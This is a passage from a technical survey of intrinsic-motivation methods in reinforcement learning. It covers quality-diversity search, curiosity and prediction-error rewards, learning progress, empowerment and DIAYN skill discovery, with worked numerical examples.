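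| | Short, light | Medium, light | Tall, light | Short, heavy | Medium, heavy | Tall, heavy | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 1 | – | – | – | 2 | 3/6 = 50% | 6 |
| Generation 1 | 3 | 4 | – | 1 | – | 2 | 4/6 = 67% | 10 |
| Generation 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | – | 2 | 5/6 = 83% | 14 |

*Coverage* is the share of cells that hold a candidate. The *QD-score* is the total performance of all the elites, so it rises when the search fills a new cell or improves an old one. The search discarded the robot with a speed of 3, even though it was faster than two of the four robots in the map at the start of that generation and as fast as another. It kept the robot with a speed of 2 because no other robot was tall and light.

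Both measures depend on the grid. Splitting each cell in two could nearly double the QD-score without any robot becoming faster. A score of 14 could also come from two robots with a speed of 7 and four empty cells, so readers need the coverage to interpret it. If no robot can be both medium in height and heavy, the coverage in the example is really 100 per cent. Mouret and Clune therefore count only cells that at least one run has filled. They also compare each elite with the best candidate any run has found for its cell, which stops naturally fast body types from dominating the result.

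"Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites" tests MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns in both halves of an eight-pixel image. The grid sorted the networks by connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites covered more of the grid and found better networks across it than a conventional evolutionary algorithm, local competition or random sampling. Its best single networks also outperformed those of the conventional algorithm, which optimised only for performance. The ancestors of its elites had often crossed many regions of the grid, which is consistent with the idea that an unremarkable candidate in one region can lead to a good one in another.

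Random sampling came second in coverage, ahead of local competition, so filling many cells does not by itself show that a search is good. Mouret and Clune published the paper as a preliminary draft and planned to redo its experiments, so the size of the advantage was provisional. MAP-Elites also needs many evaluations to fill its map well, as Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) note in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. Ten bands for each of six features make a million cells. Some versions replace the regular grid with irregular regions, so the designer can set the number of regions directly.

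### What each constraint leaves to the designer

| Constraint | What it forbids | What the designer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold | Breeding from a candidate that fails a fixed test, however novel it is | The test, its strictness and the behaviour descriptor |
| Mutual threshold | Agents that solve no maze, and mazes that no agent solves | What counts as solving, and the first mazes and agents |
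| Competition within niches | Keeping a candidate when a similar one performs better | The performance measure and the features that define similarity |

Only the hard threshold guarantees a fixed minimum level of competence. MAP-Elites accepts any candidate into an empty cell, so it can start without a seed, but a full map may still contain robots that perform very poorly.

Every row of the table includes a choice about what is worth doing, which suggests that the constraint reintroduces a task under another name. Removing the constraint would not remove the designer's influence, because plain novelty search still needs a behaviour descriptor. *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that this descriptor depends on the practitioner's beliefs.

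Still, some constraints are much closer to a task than others. The requirement to stay inside the maze doesn't favour any robot that meets it over another, although the experimenter knows that the goal is inside. The test in Chromaria is further from a task, since matching the ground has no value of its own and the researchers were interested in the variety of creatures that could do it. But a threshold that only the best candidate can pass works just like a task reward. The objection is therefore weak when the threshold is loose and gets stronger as the threshold tightens.

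The objection fully applies to MAP-Elites in its usual form, because the performance measure inside each cell is a task reward. An agent without a task reward would need a substitute computed from its own experience. Designers can also use the grid's features to express a preference more gently than by rewarding it. Mouret and Clune give the example of soft robots that rarely evolved to use a stiff, bone-like material, although their designers wanted them to. Rewarding bone could have produced robots with far too much of it. When the amount of bone is a dimension of the grid, the search looks for the best robot at each amount, so nobody has to decide in advance how much is right.

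### Learned features and moving standards

A fixed grid also limits how long a search can keep finding new things. Once the six cells in the example are full, the robots can get faster, but no new kind can appear. According to O'Reilly's *Open-endedness*, this is a general weakness of evolutionary algorithms, and even those designed to diverge soon run out of new things to find.

In *Toward Artificial Open-Ended Evolution within Lenia using Quality-Diversity*, Faldor and Cully (2024) tried to loosen this limit by learning the features. Lenia is a simulated world in which simple local rules can produce moving, lifelike shapes. They searched it with features chosen by hand and, separately, with features that a neural network learned from the shapes. Learned features can capture differences that nobody thought to measure, but some of those differences may not matter to anyone. They report signs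 of unbounded diversity, though a finite experiment can only show that new variety was still appearing when the experiment ended.

*Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) uses a standard that shifts with the population. Its algorithm ranks the shapes against one another on several measures, including how distinctive each is and how well it regulates itself, so no one has to set a minimum score. But a relative ranking always puts some shapes at the top, even when the population is getting worse.

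## Rewarding surprise and rewarding learning progress

Surprise and learning-progress objectives compute the reward from the agent's world model instead of a record of past behaviour. Surprise objectives reward the agent according to how wrong the model's predictions are, and learning-progress objectives according to how fast they improve.

### Paying the agent for its errors

Let $f(s_t, a_t)$ be the model's prediction of the next state, given the current state and action. The simplest *prediction-error reward* is the squared distance between the prediction and what actually follows:

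$$r_t = \lVert f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

If a robot expects a ball to roll 2 metres and it rolls 5, the robot earns 9 points, the square of the error. It then trains its model on the result, so the same push earns less next time. Some researchers instead use the *surprisal*, $-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the outcome. An outcome with probability 0.5 earns 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 earns 4.6.

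Surprise differs from novelty. After an evening at a roulette table, an agent has seen every number on the wheel many times, so a count bonus is almost zero. But it still can't predict the next number, so its prediction error stays high.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error. The model may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack the information or capacity to predict it, or training may have failed to find the best available model. Only the shortage of examples is a good reason to explore. Randomness causes the noisy-TV problem, but missing information can cause it too. If someone in the next room opens a door by pressing a button, a robot that can't see the button may watch the door forever.

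### Choosing what to predict

One remedy is to predict only the parts of the world that matter to the agent. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) describe an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. If the agent predicts pixels, it stays curious about the leaves indefinitely because it can't predict the position of every leaf. Pathak and colleagues wanted the model to cover only what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by someone else.

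Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module works as follows:

1. An encoder network turns each observation $s_t$ into a short list of features, $\phi(s_t)$.
2. An *inverse model* takes the features from before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. The encoder and the inverse model train together to improve this guess.
3. A *forward model* takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.
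4. The agent receives the forward model's error as its reward:

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the scale. The movement of the leaves doesn't help the inverse model tell whether the agent turned left or right, so training gives the encoder no push to represent it. With no reward from the game, an agent using this module crossed a large part of the first level of Super Mario Bros. It then explored later levels faster than an agent that started from scratch.

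The features can omit things that matter to the agent, such as another driver's vehicle. The vehicle can hit the agent, but the encoder may leave it out because the inverse model can infer little from it about what the agent just did. Distractions can also remain in the features. If the agent holds the television's remote control, a change of picture shows that it pressed the button, so the encoder has to represent the picture and the agent is drawn to the television again.

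### Curiosity alone in 54 environments

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) was the largest early test of prediction error as a reward. The researchers trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. In the main experiments, they used the game score only to evaluate the agents, not to train them.

The researchers also hid the end of each game from the agents. Otherwise, an agent that earned any positive reward at each step could learn to stay alive, which is enough for a high score in a game such as Breakout. With the ending hidden, dying sent the agent back to the start. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well.

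The study compared several prediction targets. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. The curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75 per cent of the Atari games when it predicted features from an inverse model, and in 70 per cent when it predicted features from a fixed network with random weights. Random play is an easy baseline to beat, yet the curious agent scored below it in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

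One agent trained on 2,048 copies of Super Mario Bros. at once and discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the emulator malfunctioned.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games because designers arrange them to lead players forward. In Breakout, the pattern of bricks gets more complicated each time the ball removes one, so an agent looking for surprises also scores points. This is a good explanation, but it means the results don't show that curiosity would work as well in a kitchen or a forest, where nobody has arranged for surprises to lead to skill.

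The researchers saw no noisy-TV problem in the games, so they created one in a maze of nine rooms, where agents earned a single point for reaching the goal. Agents with only that task reward never found the goal, while agents that also had curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse-model and random features, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Because these agents were also rewarded for reaching the goal, an agent with no task reward would have had even less reason to leave the television.

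### Asking a question that has a fixed answer

Random Network Distillation, which *Never Give Up* uses to measure novelty over the agent's lifetime, avoids random outcomes by changing the prediction problem. The reward is the error of a *predictor* network $\hat g$ that learns to copy a fixed, random *target* network $g$:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat g(s_{t+1}) - g(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2.$$

The target always gives the same output for the same observation, so the predictor doesn't have to predict anything random. Although the method rewards prediction error, it behaves more like a novelty reward.

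Burda and colleagues compared this reward with one for errors in predicting the next observation, keeping the rest of the agent the same. Both agents also received the game score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the random target averaged 8,152 points and the other averaged 400. The second agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action in place of the new one, which unintentionally created a noisy-TV problem at the doorway, because the agent could not reliably predict which room it would be in next.

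Without the game score, Random Network Distillation still led agents to more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and to 21 rooms in one run. But Burda and colleagues report that agents trained with the score often settled into jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges once they had collected the points they knew how to get. The researchers suggest that such states continue to earn a bonus because they are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience. The objective had become too restrictive because it kept the agent at a few dangerous spots.

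The method also failed at long-range planning. To finish the level, an agent must save two of its four keys for the last two doors and leave easier doors locked. Opening an easy door brings an immediate reward, so the agent rarely learned to save the keys.

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses a different weakness, that the bonus can be inconsistent across states. It draws the target's output from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to analyse how the bonus shrinks. The analysis assumes that different states have independent distributions, which the authors accept may not hold for similar states.

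### The dark room

An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise would not be drawn to the television, but it could avoid nearly all surprise by going into a dark, silent room and staying there. This *dark-room problem* is the standard objection to Karl Friston's *free-energy principle*, a theory from neuroscience which holds that organisms act to keep their long-term surprise low.

In an unstable world, however, avoiding surprise can take skill. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents to seek predictable situations. With no task reward, the agents learned to play Tetris and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling over. In Tetris, blocks pile up if the agent does nothing, so it has to clear rows to keep the screen predictable.

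Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, compared a surprise-avoiding agent with a surprise-seeking agent in the same environments. They fitted a probability distribution $p_\theta$ to the states each agent had seen so far in an episode. At each step, the avoider received a reward of $\log p_\theta(s_{t+1})$ and the seeker received $-\log p_\theta(s_{t+1})$. In a maze where nothing else moved, the avoider stood still and the seeker found the goal. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, the avoider caught them, which stopped the movement, and the seeker left them flying.

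Defenders of the free-energy principle reply that the dark-room problem rests on a misunderstanding of surprise. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that surprise depends on what an organism expects under its model. An animal has inherited an expectation of being fed and watered, so it would find a long stay in an empty room very surprising. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* gives a similar answer to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's restatement of the objection.

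This is a reasonable defence of the theory as an account of animals, but it doesn't help much with an agent that has no task reward. Evolution gave animals their expectations, but an engineer would have to write the agent's. A dish-washing robot built to expect clean dishes and avoid surprise would behave much as if it had a task reward for cleaning them.

### Switching between seeking and avoiding

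Hugessen and colleagues let the agent choose its direction. Earlier methods had alternated between seeking and avoiding surprise at fixed intervals. Theirs treats the two directions as a pair of slot machines and learns which one pays better. Before training, they measure the entropy $H_{\text{rand}}$ of the states that a randomly acting agent visits. At the start of each episode the agent picks a direction, and at the end it scores that choice by

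$$\left| \frac{H_{\text{agent}} - H_{\text{rand}}}{H_{\text{rand}}} \right|.$$

Suppose the random agent's entropy is 10, seeking surprise raises it to 15, and avoiding surprise lowers it to 9. Seeking surprise then scores 0.5 and avoiding it scores 0.1, so the agent mostly seeks surprise. The score rewards the larger effect, on the reasoning that an agent must have some control over its surroundings to differ much from a random one.

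The agent chose to seek surprise in the maze and to avoid it in Tetris, and did well in both. On a large map with few butterflies, it learned to catch most of them. When butterflies were dense, a random agent already caught many by bumping into them. Catching the rest would have changed the entropy very little, so the agent learned to dodge butterflies instead. The rule selects the direction in which the agent has more influence over entropy, which may not be the useful one. In simplified versions of Seaquest and Space Invaders, agents trained on the game score ended up with about the same entropy as random agents, so neither seeking nor avoiding surprise would have encouraged good play.

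### Three sources

Switching also leaves a deeper problem, because both directions reward a situation based only on how predictable it is now. Suppose an agent can watch one of three sources. Source A is fully predictable, so the squared error is always 0. Source B follows a rule the agent can learn, and its error halves with each block of practice. Source C is a fair coin, with heads coded as 1 and tails as 0. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss.

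| Block of practice | Error on A | Error on B | Error on C | Fall in B's error since the last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.25 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

An agent that seeks error starts with B. Once B's error has halved twice, it is 0.20, below the coin's 0.25, so the agent switches to the coin and never returns, although it could still remove the remaining quarter of B's original error. An agent that minimises error goes to A and stays there.

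A third agent chooses the source on which its error is falling fastest. Its error doesn't fall on A or C, so after sampling each source it practises B until it can barely improve further. If a fourth source then offered faster improvement, the agent would switch to it.

### Measuring what the agent learns

The third agent follows *learning progress*. If $\bar e(t)$ is the average of its recent errors on an activity, its learning progress over the last $\tau$ steps is

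$$LP(t) = \bar e(t-\tau) - \bar e(t).$$

The same formula works for skills, with the success rate in place of the error and the sign reversed.

*Information gain* measures how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. The agent has a probability distribution over the possible settings $\theta$ of its model. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the gain from a new observation $y$, given earlier data $D$, as the fall in entropy:

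$$IG = H[p(\theta \mid D)] - H[p(\theta \mid D, y)].$$

Suppose an agent knows that a coin is either fair or two-headed and considers both equally likely, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. If the first toss comes up tails, the coin must be fair, and the agent gains 1 bit of information. If it comes up heads, the probability of a two-headed coin rises to two thirds, and the agent gains only about 0.08 bits. Once the agent knows that the coin is fair, it gains nothing from further tosses, although it still can't predict them. Caron and colleagues prove that rewards for information gain fade to zero as the agent becomes certain enough about its environment.

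Exact information gain is expensive to compute for a large neural network. *Ensemble disagreement* is a cheaper substitute, in which the agent trains several models from different starting points and receives the variance of their predictions:

$$r_t = \operatorname{Var}_i\,[f_i(s_t, a_t)].$$

If three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the variance is 0.06. After enough tosses of a fair coin, they all predict about 0.5 and the reward nearly disappears. Disagreement has the advantage that the agent can compute it before acting, because the formula doesn't use the outcome. But if all the models make the same mistake, they agree, and the agent stays away from something it could learn.

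*Compression progress* also counts the size of the model. The total cost of an agent's experience is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. Compression progress is the fall in that total:

$$CP = \bigl[L(M_{\text{old}}) + L(D \mid M_{\text{old}})\bigr] - \bigl[L(M_{\text{new}}) + L(D \mid M_{\text{new}})\bigr].$$

A thousand alternating zeros and ones take 1,000 bits to store directly. If the rule "repeat 01 five hundred times" takes 40 bits, an agent rewarded for compression progress earns 960 for discovering it. A model could also memorise a thousand coin tosses and reproduce them without error, which would look like learning progress on those tosses. But the model would need about 1,000 bits to store them, so there would be no compression progress.

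### An algorithm for a curious robot

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner turned learning progress into a practical method in their 2007 paper. An agent in a large environment can't keep a separate error record for every situation, so their algorithm divides situations into regions as it learns:

1. Record each experience as a situation, an action and what followed. At first, all experiences belong to a single region.
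2. When a region holds more than a set number of experiences, split it in two. Place the cut so that the outcomes within each half are as similar as possible.
3. Give each region its own predictor, trained on the experiences in that region, and keep a list of its errors.
4. For each region, compute the average of the latest errors and subtract it from the average some steps earlier. The difference is the region's learning progress.
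5. List some actions the robot could take now and find the region each belongs to. Take the action whose region shows the most progress, but sometimes choose at random.
6. Observe the result, update the region's predictor and error list, and return to step 1.

The regions prevent the robot from being rewarded for false progress. Suppose it watches static, with an average error of 0.25, and then turns to a blank wall, with an error of 0. If it compared its latest error with the one before, regardless of what it was looking at, it would seem to have learned something, and it could earn a reward each time it turned from the static to the wall. With separate regions, the error on the static stays at 0.25 and the error on the wall stays at 0, so the robot earns no reward for either.

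Oudeyer and his co-authors tested the algorithm on a physical robot on a baby's play mat, with objects it could learn to handle. The robot first spent its time on situations that were easy to learn, then moved gradually to harder ones, an order nobody had programmed. It avoided situations where there was nothing to learn.

### Where learning progress goes wrong

Measured progress is noisy. In the three-source example, the agent's prediction for the coin was exactly 0.5. Suppose it is 0.6 instead, so that each head gives an error of 0.16 and each tail 0.36. A block of ten tosses with four heads has an average error of 0.28, and one with seven heads has 0.22. If the second block follows the first, the agent seems to have improved by 0.06, although it has learned nothing. By then, B's error may be falling only from 0.10 to 0.05, so the agent would leave B for the coin. Averaging over longer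 blocks reduces the noise but makes the agent slower to notice when real progress starts or stops.

Progress is also costly to compute, because the agent has to compare its present model with an earlier one. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no feasible way to measure it in large environments. In the same year, *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) offered a cheap approximation based on how the model changes over its last $k$ updates. The approximation worked on several hard benchmarks, but plain surprisal was a more robust reward across them. Randomness misleads surprisal, so this result may not carry over to noisier environments. (Some later methods for language models estimate progress from training gradients.)

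A third weakness is that the agent learns how much progress an activity offers only after training on it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber make this criticism of learning progress, information gain and compression progress alike. An agent choosing among a million possible tasks can't train on each one to find out which are worthwhile. It could learn to predict progress from past cases, but they point out that the right predictions change as the agent learns, that each example requires a round of training, and that when a model improves after a large batch of data, it is hard to tell which items caused the improvement.

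An agent rewarded for learning progress also overlooks activities that start slowly. If we add a source D whose error stays at 0.80 for five blocks and then falls quickly to zero, D looks as unpromising as the coin during those five blocks. Many skills are probably like this, because a learner has to combine several parts before any attempt succeeds. The random choices in the 2007 algorithm occasionally return the agent to D, but rarely for five blocks in a row.

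Finally, an agent can make steady progress on things that aren't worth learning. A robot in a library could memorise the order of the books on one shelf, then the next, and improve its predictions all day. Rewarding learning progress is stricter than rewarding surprise, since the agent has to learn something, but it doesn't favour knowledge that the robot could use elsewhere.

### Monitoring progress in noisy environments

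Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reduce both the cost and the noise. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two networks. One is a world model, and the other learns to predict how large the previous version of the world model's error would be in a given situation. The reward is

$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t,$$

where $g(o_t, a_t)$ is the expected error of the previous version and $\varepsilon_t$ the actual error of the current one, both on a logarithmic scale. On a screen of static, the expected and actual errors are equal on average, so the agent earns nothing on average. If the error on some activity has halved, the agent earns $\log 2$, about 0.69.

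On this scale, reducing the error from 0.80 to 0.40 earns the same reward as reducing it from 0.002 to 0.001. The agent in the three-source example would therefore earn 0.69 for every block it spent on B, and could keep practising long after the remaining error was too small to matter.

Hou and colleagues show that this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, if the noise is normally distributed with fixed variance and some further conditions hold. Their theorem proves only that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the gain, so one observation could earn more reward than another while carrying less information. The theorem therefore doesn't establish their description of the reward as rising and falling with information gain.

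Researchers tested exploration without a task reward in a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states. When the middle room had a wall of static, their agent reached 1,434 states, more than any other method. It also reached the most states, 1,340, when one of the actions replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states reached the most, 1,276.

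A second test used a car in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent could take an action that froze the car and showed it random numbers. The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited:

| Reward | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 77% | 67% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 61% |
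| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 91% | 13% |
| Random Network Distillation | 46% | 28% |

The agent controls this source of noise, and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module did as badly as expected from the remote-control example. Random Network Distillation also did worse. Its target network produces a fixed output for each observation, but the random numbers keep creating observations the predictor hasn't been trained on.

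Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least performance to noise, but four of the six other methods in the test did better without noise. Its lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because there were only five runs and its results varied by about 15 percentage points. The evidence supports using it where noise is likely, but not as a general replacement.

### Predicting progress across many goals

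A language-model agent may have thousands of goals, described in words, and can't practise them all often enough to measure its progress on each. Grouping the goals by hand requires knowing in advance which ones are related. MAGELLAN, a 2025 method by Gaven, Carta and co-authors, has the agent learn to predict its own chance of success from the wording of a goal. It estimates learning progress by comparing the current prediction with that of an earlier version of the predictor.

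The predictor can apply what it learns about one goal to others with related meanings. If the agent gets better at growing carrots, for example, the predictor can raise its estimate for growing potatoes before the agent has tried. In the paper's experiments, this was the only method that let the agent master all of a large and changing set of goals. The agent needs fewer attempts to measure its progress, because one attempt provides information about many goals. But the predictor can only generalise from progress the agent has already made, so it would still give low estimates to a group of related goals that all start slowly.

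### Predicting progress from the last advance

Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether past progress is a reliable sign of future progress. They treat an agent's experience, together with a new object it might study, as one string of bits. For any given amount of computation, there is a shortest program that can reproduce the string. For example, a program that must finish at once has to store the first thousand digits of $\pi$, but a shorter program can calculate them if it has more time. A graph of the shortest program's length against computation therefore falls in steps, and each step is a discovery. They ask whether someone who has seen the graph up to some point can tell if it will fall again.

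The answer depends on which strings the agent is likely to meet. Herrmann and Schmidhuber try three assumptions about this. The *length prior* treats strings as if typed at random, so short strings are more likely. The *algorithmic prior* treats them as the output of a randomly typed program, which favours strings that short programs can produce. The *speed prior* also favours programs that run quickly.

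Under the length and algorithmic priors, the probability of another drop is roughly

$$2^{-(t - m)},$$

where $m$ is the complexity of the model, in bits, at the last drop and $t$ is the complexity that the search has reached so far. They call the difference $t - m$, the distance covered since the last drop, the *stagnation length*. Three bits without a discovery leave a chance of about one in eight, and ten bits leave about one in a thousand. These figures are only illustrative, because the exponent also contains a correction on the scale of the logarithm of the string's length. For a string of 1,000 bits, the correction could cancel ten bits of stagnation. What the theorem establishes is the exponential trend.

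An agent has more reason to keep searching under the algorithmic prior than under the length prior. If the shortest known description is 20 bits longer than the complexity searched so far, the expected further progress is about 95 times as large under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior. Under the speed prior, it is practically zero, because the agent would already have found any good explanation.

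The theory's proofs measure effort by converting bits of complexity into running time. They do this with the *busy beaver* function, which gives the longest time a program of a given length can run before it stops. This function grows faster than any function a computer could calculate, so the theorem covers searches that no machine could carry out.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore checked the trend on a scale that computers can handle. They ran every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, for at most 100,000 steps each. This came to about 120 million programs in a system that rewrites strings of letters (2-Tag), 34 million in a one-dimensional grid of cells (Rule 110) and 2.3 billion in a minimal programming language. They compared the lengths and running times of programs that produced the same output to see how the shortest description shrank. In all three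 systems, the average remaining progress fell as the time since the last advance grew. The results under the speed prior were less pessimistic than in the theory.

The three systems are very different, so the trend probably doesn't depend on one choice of computer. But the outputs came from tiny programs, and the tests involved no agent. The graphs also show the best description available at each level of effort. A neural network may stop improving because its training has stalled, even when a better description is available. Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a well-calibrated learner stays close to the best possible curve, an assumption that still needs testing.

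If the result does carry over, an agent choosing between activities should give much more weight to how recently it made progress than to how much progress it made. Methods such as MAGELLAN instead rank activities by the size of their recent progress. Suppose the error on one activity fell by 0.30 five blocks ago and has not changed since, while the error on another fell by 0.02 in the last block. An agent that compares progress over the last ten blocks chooses the first activity, and one that follows Herrmann and Schmidhuber chooses the second.

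Neither rule helps with source D, whose progress starts late. The theorem supports giving up on it, since late discoveries are rare under all three priors. However, Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that these priors describe the natural world well. Living things and the weather seem to have new regularities to discover at one level after another, so a long history of discoveries may predict further progress better than the time since the last one. They also accept that an experienced agent could judge an object by its content. After working through many mathematical proofs, for example, it could learn to expect more progress from a proof than from a page of random digits, even if neither had yielded anything so far.

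## Rewarding control over the environment

An agent rewarded for learning progress can get better at predicting its world without learning to change anything in it. Control objectives instead reward the agent for what it can make happen. *Empowerment* scores a situation by how many different outcomes the agent could reach from it, while *skill discovery* trains a set of behaviours that lead to different outcomes.

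### Counting the outcomes within reach

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted one measure that would explain why a bacterium does better near sugar, a chimpanzee with high rank and a person with money in the bank. In each case, they argued, the advantage is having more options. They treat the agent's actions as messages that travel through the environment to the agent's own sensors. Let $A^n$ be a sequence of $n$ actions and $S_{t+n}$ the observation at the end of it. Empowerment is

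$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n}).$$

The *mutual information* $I$ is the average number of bits that the final observation reveals about which action sequence the agent chose. Empowerment is the maximum of $I$ over all the ways of choosing sequences. Engineers call this maximum the *channel capacity*, the most information a communication channel can carry. An agent whose actions never affect its observations has an empowerment of zero.

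When each action has only one possible outcome, the formula for empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in their introduction, *Empowerment*. Suppose a robot on a large tiled floor can move one tile north, south, east or west, or stay put, and senses only which tile it is on. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays where it is.

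| Steps | Tiles within reach from a corner | Empowerment in the corner | Tiles within reach in the open | Empowerment in the open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.58 bits | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 6 | 2.58 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| 5 | 21 | 4.39 bits | 61 | 5.93 bits |

The robot has 25 sequences of two actions, but in the open they lead to only 13 tiles because some sequences end in the same place, such as north then east and east then north. For a 10 by 10 maze with inner walls, Salge and colleagues give five-step values that range from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) in the most confined squares to 5.52 bits (46 reachable squares) in the best connected.

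Empowerment handles the noisy television well. If a button replaces the picture with a random one, the new picture reveals at most whether the agent pressed the button, which is no more than one bit of information, however many pictures there are.

### Options that go unused

An agent can act on this measure by computing the empowerment of every state one step away and moving to the one with the highest value, as *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes. The robot on the tiled floor leaves the corner and moves into open space. More generally, the agent avoids getting stuck or broken, because a broken robot has no options. Salge and colleagues compare this to owning a corkscrew, which most people would rather have even with no bottle to open.

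An agent rewarded for empowerment has no reason to open a bottle, because empowerment measures what the agent could do. Once a robot is far enough from every wall, it can stay there for good. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls empowerment a measure of possibility and not of actual reward. If the charging socket is in a narrow alcove, the robot will avoid the alcove unless it looks far enough ahead to predict that a flat battery would leave it with no options.

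It also has no reason to learn. Salge and colleagues write that empowerment is "not designed to *explore*", and that an agent which knows little about its environment is perfectly satisfied if its empowerment is high. They see it as a complement to curiosity. (A later section describes an environment in which an agent that seeks empowerment skips the one informative action.)

The number of steps also matters. With one step, a robot in the middle of a three-by-three cell scores the same as one in an open field. With 100 steps, a robot in the maze can reach all 100 squares from anywhere, so every square scores 6.64 bits and the measure no longer guides the robot. Long horizons also take a lot of computation, since five actions give 3,125 sequences over five steps and about 95 trillion over twenty.

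### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

Skill discovery makes the agent practise its options. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced the best-known method, DIAYN. The policy receives a label $z$ along with the state, and a *skill* is the way the policy behaves under one label. The objective is to make the label and the states the agent visits share as much information as possible:

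$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S).$$

$H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees what the agent does, and $H(Z \mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing a state. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that this is a kind of empowerment, with whole skills in place of single actions. The method trains a classifier to guess the label:

1. Draw a label at random, with equal probabilities, and keep it for the whole episode.
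2. Let the policy act, given the state and the label.
3. Show the classifier each state the agent visits. If it gives the true label a probability of $q(z \mid s)$, reward the agent with

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that label.

4. Train the policy to increase this reward, with a bonus for acting as randomly as possible.
5. Train the classifier to guess better, and return to step 1.

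With four skills, a classifier guessing at random gives the true label a probability of 0.25, and the agent's reward is zero. The reward rises to 1.28 when that probability is 0.9, and to $\log 4$, about 1.39, when it is 1. The agent and the classifier both gain from a correct guess, so training is more stable than in methods where two networks compete. The bonus for randomness is meant to push the skills apart. If two skills are close together, random actions will sometimes carry one into states the other visits, making them harder for the classifier to distinguish.

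A simulated two-legged runner, the half-cheetah, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many curves, though never in a straight line. On two classic problems, balancing a pole and driving a car out of a valley, some of the skills solved the task although the agent had never received the task's reward. When trained on a task reward, agents that started with a learned skill improved faster than agents starting from scratch, but the comparison left out the time spent learning the skills.

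### Why standing still is enough

The reward depends on how well the classifier can tell the skills apart, not on how much they differ. Suppose a humanoid robot has 50 labels and raises its left arm to a different angle for each. If the classifier can tell the angles apart perfectly, the robot earns the maximum reward of $\log 50$, about 3.91, at every step. Walking to 50 different rooms couldn't earn more, and would probably earn less because the classifier can't tell the journeys apart until they diverge.

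Eysenbach and colleagues warned that a slight difference in states makes skills distinguishable but not necessarily meaningfully diverse. Their bonus for randomness helps, since a shaking arm makes neighbouring angles hard to tell apart, but it pushes the skills only as far apart as the arm shakes. Later work found that the problem is common. Meier and Mujika (2022), in *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, explain that an agent with many sensor readings can encode its label in a few of them and leave the rest of the environment unexplored. Earlier methods had therefore relied on people to choose which readings the classifier received.

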